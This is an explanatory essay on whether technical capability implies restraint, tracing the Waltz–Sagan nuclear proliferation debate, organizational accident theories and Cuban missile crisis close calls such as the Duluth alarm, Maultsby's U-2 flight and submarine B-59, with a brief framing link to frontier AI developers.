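# Does the capability of an actor imply restraint? The nuclear close calls and what they mean for AI

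## The claim that ability brings restraint, and the dispute between Waltz and Sagan

A nuclear close call is an event that could have led to a catastrophe, such as an accidental detonation or a launch on a false alarm, if one or a few things had gone differently. The United States, the Soviet Union, Russia, India and Pakistan have all had them. These events are relevant to the common assumption that an actor able enough to build a dangerous technology will also be careful enough not to cause a catastrophe with it. Political scientists have argued over this assumption since at least 1981, when Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, defended the slow spread of nuclear weapons. His best-known opponent is Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University who studies how military organizations handle those weapons. The assumption now comes up in arguments about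 artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build the most advanced AI systems are also able organizations, and some of their leaders describe the technology as dangerous.

People who assume that capability implies restraint usually treat three claims as one: that capable actors do not want a catastrophe, that they do not gamble with one, and that their organizations can prevent one. *Capability* is the technical and organizational ability to build and operate a technology that could cause a catastrophe. *Leaders' restraint* is the unwillingness of those in charge to choose a catastrophic act or to gamble on one. The definition includes gambling because a leader who makes a nuclear threat to win a concession may risk war without wanting it. *Organizational control* is an organization's ability to prevent a catastrophe that its leaders do not want.

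Leaders can be fully restrained and still lack control over their organizations. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) mentions a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once on a flight out of Miami. Mechanics had fitted new oil plugs to all the engines without the sealing rings. Presumably nobody at the airline wanted the aircraft to crash or was gambling with its safety, and the spare engines were themselves a precaution. A government can be in the same position with its warheads. It may dread nuclear war and refuse every gamble, yet still depend on thousands of mechanics, guards, pilots and radar operators whom its leaders never meet. The argument that nuclear war will not happen because leaders do not want it holds only if their organizations reliably do what they want.

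The assumption is most persuasive when applied to individuals. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei suggests that the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do so "may even be negatively correlated". Amodei heads Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. He reasons that someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. He names exceptions, including the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and he fears that AI will break the correlation by giving expert skill to people who lack the discipline to acquire it. His argument is only about motive, so it does not cover accidents, such as a pathogen escaping from a careful laboratory.

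### Waltz's argument of 1981

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and expected the number to rise slowly to perhaps ten, twelve or eighteen. Most people thought each addition would make the world more dangerous. Waltz found this odd, since it amounted to predicting that new nuclear states would do to one another what the existing ones had not done in 35 years. His case rests on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker fear the punishment that would follow. Scholars who likewise expect deterrence to keep new nuclear states careful are called *proliferation optimists*.

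Waltz argued that states take less care when they expect a war to do them little harm. A state that goes to war with conventional weapons does not know whether it will win or lose, but it knows that even defeat will do limited damage. When both sides have nuclear weapons, he wrote, "one is uncertain about surviving or being annihilated". He contrasted Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis with Britain and France in 1853 and 1854, which blundered into the Crimean War on scant information because they expected an easy victory.

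The next premise is that nobody needs to be clever to see how destructive a nuclear war would be. Leaders misjudge conventional campaigns because the outcomes are hard to estimate, but the outcome of a nuclear exchange is easy to estimate. A state can lose at least as many cities as its enemy can deliver warheads, and even a large error in that estimate would not change the conclusion. Rulers therefore need not be rational in any demanding sense, only "sensitive to costs", a phrase Waltz took from the political scientist Shai Feldman. His examples were two rulers whom Westerners often called mad. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain as soon as it seemed possible that British troops would intervene, and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya kept the 1977 air raids between Libya and Egypt from escalating.

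Waltz thought it a mistake to calculate the losses from a nuclear war, but simple arithmetic makes his point clearer. An attack is worthwhile only if the gain *G* is larger than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of nuclear retaliation and *L* is the loss it would bring. If *L* is a thousand times *G*, any chance of retaliation above one in a thousand should be enough to deter. Deterrence can therefore work even when retaliation is uncertain and the attacker has only a rough estimate of *p*.

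Waltz's next premise is that nuclear weapons are small, light, and easy to hide and move, and that a weak state needs only a few. He imagined a state that had ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals suppose it had more. In his account, a deterrent force must meet three requirements: part of it must survive an attack, it must not have to fire early on what may be a false alarm, and it must not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use. He thought a small arsenal could meet all three without the control problems of the American and Soviet ones. A state that builds such weapons will have trained engineers, and a state that buys them will have to hire some. He wrote that new owners have "every incentive" to look after their weapons, since a warhead that struck another country by accident would invite retaliation.

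Waltz wrote more about unstable governments than about accidents. He argued that an unstable government has too short an attention span to start a weapons programme that pays off only after many years, and that soldiers who want to seize power prefer troops to warheads. If a state that already had nuclear weapons fell into turmoil, he could not see why either faction would use them: "Who would they aim at?" He granted that one side in a civil war might still fire one, but called that a national tragedy, not an international one. Weak civilian control over the military did not worry him either, because he thought generals dislike uncertainty and nothing is more uncertain than a nuclear battlefield. He never said the risk was zero, but when he returned to accidents near the end of the paper, he classed them among the "minor worries".

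The premises about stakes and visible consequences give a good reason to expect restraint from leaders, and Waltz had some evidence for it, though it came from few states and few decades. For organizational control, he offered only an incentive and the remark that all nuclear states had so far come through the period when their forces were crude. An incentive does not guarantee control, since airlines have every incentive to seal their oil plugs and have still failed to do so. If the loss is so large that a tiny chance of deliberate retaliation should frighten a ruler, then a tiny yearly chance of an accident should be frightening as well. Fear makes a ruler less likely to attack, but it does not by itself make an accident less likely.

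### Sagan's reply from organization theory

Sagan took up that gap in a 1994 article, which he revised as *More Will Be Worse*, his chapter in his book with Waltz. He is the leading *proliferation pessimist*, a scholar who expects more nuclear states to mean more accidents, unauthorized acts or wars. Pessimists like him do not think that new nuclear states have mad rulers. In a summary on Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* page, Sagan notes that military organizations and civilian bureaucracies control nuclear weapons, rather than states and statesmen. He criticizes the optimists for treating what rational states should do as a prediction of what real states will do.

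In this account, leaders mean to act rationally, but they depend on large organizations to inform their beliefs, supply their options and carry out their decisions. Those organizations have only limited, or "bounded", rationality. They follow standard procedures, settle for the first acceptable option, and tend to pursue a measurable target until they lose sight of the purpose behind it. They also contain units and people with interests of their own.

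A case from the 1950s shows several of these habits. The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, planned to fly them in a crisis to bases around the edge of the Soviet Union. The plan grew out of routines from the Second World War, when the air force had faced no air strikes on its long-range bomber bases. By the mid-1950s, a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed the aircraft on the ground. Air force rules increased the danger by requiring the command to pack each base's facilities close together to save money on pipes and roads. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out these problems. Every American leader wanted the bombers to survive, and their survival was plainly in the country's interest, but officers resisted because they feared outside interference and embarrassment before Congress. The plans changed only after the analysts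 went around the command and briefed senior air force leaders directly.

Sagan argues that organizations tend to review what they do only after it has failed. In the 1970s the Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages to its missile submarine base through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, which it thought safe from spies. It also put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there because of the cable. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable, and the Soviet General Staff kept using it until a spy told Moscow about the tap. Organizations may learn little even from a known failure, because of what Sagan calls the politics of blame. Senior people have good reason to blame the operator, since that clears them, and firing an operator costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this and keep quiet about incidents when they can.

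Some of Sagan's evidence also concerns leaders' restraint. He found that senior American officers kept recommending preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, well after presidents had ruled it out. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the country might otherwise drift down "a suicidal path". Truman rejected such a war largely on moral and political grounds, and Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a ruined continent after winning. Sagan argues that the restraint came from particular civilians who could overrule their officers, and that some new nuclear states have no such civilians, though he does not claim that the United States came close to attacking. His argument is a real problem for Waltz, who held that the weapons themselves make whoever has them cautious.

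Waltz had asked why new nuclear states should find safety harder than the old ones did. Sagan gives several reasons. Poorer states build cruder weapons. United Nations inspectors who examined Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War found so much uranium crammed into the core that, one of them said, a rifle bullet could set it off. Secrecy shields a programme from outside review and rules out full-scale tests of safety features. Neighbouring states have very little time to check a warning from the start, whereas the superpowers had hours in the bomber age and about thirty minutes in the 1960s. Leaders who fear a strike on the capital may hand launch authority to junior commanders. Waltz had also asked who the target would be, but political unrest can cause an accident without anyone choosing a target, for example through a firefight at a storage site or a hasty move of warheads. Unrest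 can also lead those in charge to gamble. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the Chinese marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China, apparently aware of the risk, because the programme needed a public success to protect it from radicals.

Sagan conceded that no new nuclear state had yet had a catastrophic weapons accident, but he predicted that this would not last. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), called the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. But Sagan's position also has a weakness, because his forecast has no date and so no quiet period, however long, can refute it. Neither man gave way. In *Waltz Responds*, a 2010 exchange, Waltz pointed out that there were nine nuclear states, where President Kennedy had feared fifteen to twenty by 1975.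 In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan accused him of exaggerating how far the weapons keep the peace. India and Pakistan have since become the main test of who was right about new nuclear states.

### Whether organizations can run hazardous technology safely

The dispute about proliferation rests on an older one about accidents of every kind. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. According to the theory, serious accidents are bound to occur in systems that combine *interactive complexity* with *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one failure quickly sets off the next, leaving little time or slack to step in. For example, two small faults, each harmless alone,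 may combine in a way no designer considered. The operators' readings then make no sense, and by the time the operators have worked out what is happening, the failure has spread. Perrow wrote of Three Mile Island, "The system caused the accident, not the operators," a line quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*. He concluded that people should not build a system at all if such an accident would be disastrous enough.

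The usual remedy is redundancy, but Perrow argued that adding back-ups can make things worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the others. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Sagan argues that organizations also keep adding back-ups for political reasons, because they must be seen to do something after an accident or because a subunit gains budget and staff from them.

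Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite view. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, dates their work to the mid-1980s and names Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and herself as its founders, with Karl Weick joining soon after. They studied air traffic control, flight operations on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and the Pacific Gas and Electric power grid. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, La Porte and Consolini described the puzzle in a 1991 paper. Some organizations run hazardous, complex and tightly coupled technology far more reliably than organization theory would predict. The resulting thesis, called *high reliability theory*, is that well-designed and well-led organizations can run such technology almost without failure.

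High reliability theorists set four conditions for safety. Leaders must consistently make safety the priority. Every critical task must have back-up people and equipment. Those nearest the danger must have the authority to act, and enough shared training and culture to act alike; on an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Finally, the organization must learn from simulations and imagined failures as well as from its own accidents and near-accidents, because relying on trial and error alone would be too dangerous. As Sagan describes the theorists' view, good organization makes up for individual weakness, so people need not be perfectly rational.

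Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both schools have framed the question badly. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Organization Studies* that the Berkeley group's examples lack the two dangerous properties. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, with separate sectors, limited handovers and wide gaps between aircraft. The Berkeley researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or cancel flying in bad weather and no other goal seriously competed with safety. The people in these organizations also understood almost all the technical aspects of their work. By contrast, the Space Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems, out of some 4,000 critical components.

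In their view, Perrow identified the danger correctly but gave up too soon, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Their deeper objection is that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but accidents can happen even when every part does. When the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during descent, they produced a spurious signal. The software treated it as touchdown, just as its engineers had been told to expect, and shut off the engines. Conversely, an operator who prevents an accident by breaking a bad rule acts safely but unreliably.

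The criticism of the Berkeley research is hard to answer, at least for anyone who wants to apply the findings to nuclear forces in a crisis. The criticism of Perrow is right in principle but hard to apply to nuclear weapons. Much of their tight coupling is deliberate, and loosening it would weaken deterrence, because a force that can retaliate within minutes deters better than one that takes a week.

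### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver named that difficulty the *always/never dilemma*. A weapon must always work when ordered and never work otherwise, but serving one aim can harm the other. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the United States Senate, Feaver (2017) explained why both aims matter. If an enemy believes that a clever first strike could leave the arsenal unusable, it has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. Yet a single accidental or unauthorized detonation might start a war.

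His simplest example is the delegation of launch authority. A president who fears that an enemy will destroy the capital, leaving nobody able to order a reply, can tell commanders in the field to fire on their own judgment if that happens. The enemy then gains nothing by killing the president, which helps with "always". But any of those commanders may misread a confused situation and fire, which harms "never".

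According to Sagan, Saddam Hussein authorized senior officers during the 1991 Gulf War to launch chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad, and a mere loss of communications with the capital could have counted as evidence. On January 28, 1991, American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra. The explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. Iraqi officers with less information could have mistaken a similar blast nearer Baghdad for a nuclear strike.

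Technical devices ease the dilemma without removing it. American engineers fitted some weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code, and with sensors that block detonation unless the weapon has moved as it would in a real delivery. Feaver worries about the people around the devices. The more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to find work-arounds to do their jobs, and the commanders may not know about them. He calls this the paradox of control.

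Sagan concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in a passage reprinted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that political leaders had asked the military commands "to do the impossible", and that the commands did better than anyone should have expected. He did not blame incompetence for the problems he found. If he is right, greater capability will not remove the problem, because able people in a well-run organization still face contradictory orders. Asking less of them would help. In *More Will Be Worse* he proposed that the United States and Russia keep very small arsenals, with weapon components stored apart from the missiles and aircraft and with civilians in charge of the warheads. This is close to Leveson's advice to loosen the coupling, but the weapons would take longer to launch when ordered.

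### What each theory predicts about close calls

The theories imply different predictions about the historical record. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan tried to check two of them, normal accident theory and high reliability theory, against formerly classified American files. The theorists did not always state their predictions, but the predictions follow from the mechanisms they described. Waltz belongs in the comparison too, although he wrote about incentives rather than accidents as such.

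| Theory | How often close calls occur | What stops them | What the organization learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz's deterrence argument | Seldom, and mostly while a force is new and crude | Care taken by owners who fear retaliation | Enough to outgrow the crude stage |
| High reliability theory | Seldom in a well-run organization, and less often with time | Back-ups, and trained people with authority to act | A good deal, including from small failures |
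| Normal accident theory, with Sagan's additions | Repeatedly, in combinations nobody foresaw, even in good organizations | Often luck, spare time, or someone's judgment outside the rules | Little; operators take the blame and similar faults return |
| Leveson's systems approach | As often as the design and its trade-offs allow | Designs that remove a hazard or slow its spread | It depends on whether investigators look beyond the operator and the broken part |

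Counting close calls will do little to resolve the dispute between Waltz and Sagan. An incident that a safety device stopped can be taken as proof that the device works or as a warning that the system keeps producing such incidents, and operators who fear blame leave some incidents out of the records. Better evidence is whether a planned safeguard or something unplanned stopped each event, and whether the same kind of fault happened again.

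People can also gradually accept the warning signs of a recurring fault as normal because nothing bad has followed so far. This is called *normalization of deviance*. Foam had broken off the Space Shuttle's fuel tank on many launches, and engineers had known of the problem for years. When a piece struck the shuttle Columbia during its last ascent, in 2003, senior managers grouped the strike with earlier ones that had done no serious harm. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

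## Cuba, October 1962: cautious leaders and forces they did not fully control

Waltz used Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis as his examples of nuclear caution, and he was largely right about both men. The crisis began when an American U-2 spy plane photographed unfinished Soviet missile sites in western Cuba on October 14, 1962 (Norris, 2012, *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*). Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had sent the missiles secretly. He resented both the American lead in nuclear weapons and the American missiles in Turkey, according to the Air Force Historical Support Division's *1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*. On October 22 President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, and he readied forces for an invasion. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles after Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to take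 the American missiles out of Turkey. There is good evidence that both leaders wanted to avoid a war. When a Soviet missile brought down another U-2 over Cuba on October 27 and killed its pilot, Kennedy chose not to strike back. According to his brother Robert, he had also asked whether the first clash at sea could be with something other than a submarine, "almost anything but that". In a letter to Kennedy quoted in *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), Khrushchev complained about an American aircraft that had strayed over Soviet territory, and warned that his side could have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber and taken "a fateful step".

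Kennedy also raised the alert level of American forces to DEFCON 3 on October 22, on a scale where 5 is normal readiness and 1 is war. The Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2 two days later. An alert makes a surprise attack less tempting, because more weapons would survive it. It also moves weapons out of storage and gives them to more people in more places, who have less time to check what they hear. This is the always/never dilemma in practice, and several of that month's close calls followed from it.

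### The intruder at Duluth

The Air Defense Command, whose fighters would have met Soviet bombers over North America, sent some of its aircraft to small airfields that an enemy was less likely to hit. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, a secret history that McMullen, Volan and other historians at the command wrote soon afterwards, reports that planners had expected the fighters to stay for a few hours, not weeks. Siskiyou County Airport in California had almost nothing except a runway and a converted dental van. At Williams Air Force Base in Arizona, a civilian contractor spilled 15 or 20 gallons of jet fuel under his own truck while servicing an armed fighter, and airmen pulled him out of the cab before he could drive off.

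Orders also conflicted. Air Force safety rules required that a pilot carrying a nuclear weapon between bases be able to drop it in an emergency, since a fire on landing might be worse. But the continental air defence headquarters ordered a configuration that made dropping it impossible. One air division noticed the contradiction and told its units to stop ferrying weapons, but its superiors overruled it. Meanwhile, Strategic Air Command bombers began landing at the same airfields without notice, including eight at Duluth, Minnesota, on October 23. The regional air defence headquarters did not have all the routes those bombers would fly in a war, which it needed to let them pass safely.

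Late on October 25, a guard at the air defence centre in Duluth mistook a large animal, probably a bear, for an intruder climbing the fence and shot at it. Sabotage might have been the first move of a Soviet attack, so the alarm went out to other bases. According to McMullen and colleagues, the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron heard a klaxon it could not identify, decided that "discretion was the better part of valor", and sent its alert aircraft toward take-off. A recall reached the pilots before they left the ground.

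Sagan places the klaxon mix-up at Volk Field in Wisconsin, where faulty wiring turned the sabotage alarm into the signal to take off for war. In his version, an officer drove onto the airfield flashing his lights to stop the aircraft. MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* quotes a pilot named Dan Barry, who also remembered waiting on the tarmac at Volk that night. The Air Force history is much closer to the event, but it shows that the squadron had aircraft at both bases, so it does not rule out Sagan's version. The two accounts agree on the main point that crews of F-106 fighters armed with nuclear rockets prepared to take off because of an alarm that meant something else. Each aircraft had a single pilot, and Sagan told Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* that, once in the air, only the pilot's determination and training would have stood in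 the way of the weapon's use.

Standing alert procedures, not a decision by Kennedy, had sent the crews to their aircraft, and the scare ended before Washington could get involved. Even a take-off would have been several steps short of war. The pilots would have found no Soviet bombers over Wisconsin, and the real danger was that they might have met American ones. The history also records that Air Force inspectors found no fault in how crews at the region's dispersal fields handled their weapons, and that emergency operations there caused only one minor aircraft accident.

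### A test launch at Vandenberg and new missiles at Malmstrom

On October 26, a few hours after the alarm at Duluth, the Air Force launched an unarmed long-range missile over the Pacific from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, which was mainly a missile test site. According to Sagan, the Air Force had responded to the alert by fitting nuclear warheads to other test missiles there and aiming them at Soviet targets, but it had not cancelled this previously scheduled test. Apparently nobody senior had asked how the launch might look to Soviet observers, who could have known about the warheads without knowing about the test.

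This event needed no intervention to end safely, since the missile flew its course. The danger was probably small, because Soviet forces had no satellites in 1962 that could detect a launch, and a single missile heading for the Pacific would have been a strange way to start a war. The launch is better evidence about control, because it shows that a routine order could remain in force during a crisis, even while the president was trying to weigh every signal he sent to Moscow.

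At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the Air Force was hurrying its first Minuteman missiles into service. The Minuteman burned solid fuel and could launch far sooner than older missiles. The first became operational on October 27, according to Russell's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. The design included safeguards to keep any one crew from launching alone. Sagan found that, in the rush, officers at Malmstrom gained the ability to bypass those safeguards, but he did not find that anyone tried to. Kennedy and his advisers wanted the missiles ready and presumably had no idea what the crews could do. Until the Air Force finished the control system, the president's sole control over launching the missiles depended on the crews' discipline.

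### The U-2 over Chukotka

Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in a U-2 at midnight local time on October 27, heading for the North Pole to collect air samples from a Soviet nuclear test. It was a routine mission that nobody had suspended. Neither the White House nor the Pentagon's leaders were paying attention to it, according to the National Security Archive (2008), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The northern lights kept Maultsby from taking his bearings from the stars, and he drifted west on the way back. Just before noon Washington time, around the time he should have been landing, he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula.

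Soviet MiG fighters took off with orders to shoot Maultsby down. He heard an unknown voice on the radio telling him to turn right, which would have taken him deeper into Soviet territory. He asked the speaker to confirm a code and got no answer. Then he picked up Russian music, realized where he was and turned for Alaska. The MiGs followed for 300 miles until they had to refuel. Maultsby was low on fuel too. HistoryNet reports that he shut down his engine at high altitude at 1:28 p.m. Washington time and began to glide.

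The Alaskan Air Command had sent up two F-102 fighters to bring him home and keep the MiGs out of American airspace. Under the DEFCON 3 procedures, ground crews had replaced the fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear ones, and existing safety rules allowed the pilots to carry them fully ready on any active air defence mission. A pilot needed the president's authority to fire one, but nothing in the aircraft would have stopped him from firing without it. Lewis and colleagues quote Sagan as saying that the only control left was "the discipline of the individual pilots".

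At about 1:40 p.m., Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, learned that the U-2 was missing. Maultsby had crossed the Soviet border more than an hour and a half earlier and was already gliding. The Air Force had meanwhile allowed another U-2 to set out on the same route. Kennedy responded that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word", according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis 60 Most Dangerous Day* (2022).

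Maultsby landed safely in Alaska, helped by his own judgment about the false instructions, his aircraft's gliding range and the MiGs' shortage of fuel. Soviet commanders, to their credit, did not treat the intruder as the start of a bombing raid. Neither government's leaders did anything to end the incident, because they could not have acted in time.

### What happened aboard B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on October 1. Each carried one nuclear torpedo, according to the National Security Archive (2022), although Lewis and colleagues put the number at three. The United States Navy did not know about these weapons. It was hunting the submarines to make them surface, and signalled to them by dropping practice depth charges. The State Department described the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry on October 24, but the submarine commanders later said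 they never received the message (National Security Archive, 2012). One of the American captains admitted in 2002 that the charges may have sounded very different to the submarine crews.

On October 27, American destroyers dropped practice charges above the submarine B-59, which surfaced that evening. The ships' deck logs firmly establish these events. The intentions of the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, are less certain, because accounts of them rely on differing memories that became public only in the 1990s.

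Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, gave the best-known account. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he described temperatures of 45 to 50 degrees Celsius in the compartments, carbon dioxide near a deadly level and men fainting at their posts. After about four hours, an explosion stronger than the rest went off. Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach Moscow, summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to ready it. By Orlov's account, he shouted, "Maybe the war has already started up there," and "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then controlled his anger and, after consulting Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, decided to surface.

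Arkhipov gave a different account at a Moscow conference in 1997. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* places the dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when aircraft flew 20 or 30 metres above the conning tower, blinded the men on it with searchlights and fired their cannon. Arkhipov said a commander could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive. Once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or near it: "That is war." But Savitsky was too dazzled to give any order, and when he could see again, it was clear that the shells were passing alongside. Arkhipov did not mention the nuclear torpedo or his own part in the events.

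Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines and so was not there, described the incident in a 2012 interview with the National Security Archive. He agreed with Arkhipov that the crisis came on the surface and with Orlov that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo. By his account, Savitsky tried to go below, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. In this version, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, whereas in Orlov's account, Savitsky gave it to him in person.

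Savitsky therefore probably called for the nuclear torpedo, believing that war had begun or might have. Two more crew members later supported this claim, although neither they nor Orlov saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had reason to leave it out of his account, since he thought the press was using the story to disgrace the navy. Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine B-59* notes that other commanders doubted that Savitsky would have given such an order. None of the evidence proves that he would have fired the torpedo, and preparing it would still have left time to reconsider.

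The evidence about who had to agree to a launch is weaker. Lewis and colleagues write that a launch from B-59 required the consent of three senior officers, but they give no source for the rule, and neither Orlov nor Arkhipov mentions it. Orlov says only that Savitsky consulted the other two. The written instructions that Arkhipov quoted covered conventional weapons, which a captain could use on orders from the navy's commander or if his boat came under attack. The captains had oral instructions for the nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive, these allowed its use if an American attack breached the hull. Lewis and colleagues, following Ketov, write that they also allowed it if the submarine came under fire on the surface, which is close to what Savitsky thought was happening. On a third boat, B-130, the weapons officer reportedly told the captain that he could not arm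 the torpedo without permission from headquarters.

Officers on the same mission thus seem to have understood their authority differently, which would be more worrying than a clear rule that one man nearly broke. This disagreement also complicates the popular version, which dates from 2002, when Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported. Ketov's account supports something like that, but in Orlov's, Savitsky restrained himself and took advice from two colleagues. Arkhipov was senior to Savitsky in the brigade, so his opinion would have mattered with or without a formal veto.

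Kennedy knew about the submarines and had discussed the signalling charges with his advisers, but he did not know what the boats carried. Officials in Moscow knew, but could not reliably contact the submarines. Whatever happened on the tower, the men on board ended the danger.

### Two false warnings

America's large warning radars faced north, toward the Soviet Union, and could not detect a launch from Cuba, so the Air Force improvised a southern warning system, code-named Falling Leaves, from radars built for other jobs. Shortly before 9 a.m. on October 28, operators of one of these radars, at Moorestown, New Jersey, told the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) that a nuclear weapon would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* explains that a satellite had come into view while someone was running a tape that simulated an attack, and the operators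 mistook the two together for a missile.

The Moorestown radar operators had orders to report a threat at once. Sagan found that the other radars that should have checked their report were not working at the time. The unit that normally warned Moorestown about passing satellites was busy with other duties because of the crisis. NORAD passed on the alert, and the predicted impact time of 9:02 passed without an explosion at Tampa. Kennedy hardly had time to take part. The alert also predicted only a single missile, which gave officers a reason to wait for the impact before doing anything irreversible. Waiting would have been much harder if the tape had shown dozens of missiles.

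The last false warning came in November, after the missiles had begun to leave Cuba. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a code for warning his handlers of an imminent Soviet attack. He was to telephone twice, one minute apart, and breathe three times into the receiver without speaking. Soviet agents had arrested him on October 22. When the calls came, Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, was supposed to inform London and Washington. Cowell guessed correctly that Penkovsky's captors had the code and, according to Lewis and colleagues, told neither. Penkovsky's American handler reported the signal, but his superiors checked further before treating it as real. If Cowell had been wrong, his government would have lost the warning it had recruited Penkovsky to give.

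### Restraint and control in October 1962

Kennedy and Khrushchev both refused to choose war, and each made concessions to avoid one, but they were less careful about risking one. Khrushchev had shipped missiles to Cuba in secret and sent nuclear torpedoes to sea with crews he could barely contact. According to the naval writer Norman Polmar, whom Arkhipov cites, he also threatened to have submarines destroy American ships if they searched Soviet merchant vessels. Kennedy prepared an invasion without knowing what forces it would face. At dawn on October 27, Vanity Fair reports, Soviet troops moved nuclear cruise missiles to a firing position 15 miles from the American naval base at Guantanamo, and Washington did not find out. Both leaders pulled back out of the fear that Waltz described, but only after taking risks whose size they could not judge.

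Even governments that tried to be careful had imperfect control of their forces. On October 27, Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, kept his bombers from dispersing because he believed that "mobilisation had sometimes caused war". Crews of British nuclear bombers unanimously recall sitting in their cockpits that afternoon at five minutes' readiness, although the official record says fifteen. Some accounts suggest that their commander, Sir Kenneth Cross, raised the alert without ministers' full knowledge. Others hold that he stayed in touch with the Ministry of Defence and acted within his authority. Lewis and colleagues could not establish why the crews moved to a higher level of readiness or why they came down from it.

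The events of that month give some support to high reliability theory. Someone recalled the fighters after the alarm at Duluth, and NORAD did not treat one radar report as proof of an attack. But no safety plan included Maultsby's long glide or the blocked stairway on B-59, and Arkhipov could just as easily have been on one of the other three submarines.

The organizations' own records fit Sagan's prediction that they would learn little. In *The Limits of Safety*, excerpted on the blog JFKCountercoup2 (2012), he notes that the official reports on Falling Leaves mentioned no serious false warnings and recommended setting up the same system in any future superpower crisis. The Soviet submarine commanders left the B-59 incident out of a report they drafted for their superiors in December 1962, and according to the National Security Archive they tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years.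 The Air Force did learn from the bear incident and changed the klaxon system at Duluth, but this was a simple repair that did not require anyone to admit to having nearly started a war.

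## American nuclear weapons dropped, burned and mislaid: 1961, 1968 and 2007

The Air Force changed a klaxon after the bear incident at Duluth, but one repair does not show whether an organization gets safer with experience. According to high reliability theory, a well-run force will have fewer accidents as it learns. Sagan expects similar faults to return. The US Air Force is a fair test of both views because it has handled large numbers of nuclear weapons for decades and many of its accident files are now public. In 1961, one of its bombers dropped two hydrogen bombs on North Carolina. In 1968, another crashed in Greenland carrying four hydrogen bombs, and in 2007 the service lost track of six nuclear warheads for a day and a half.

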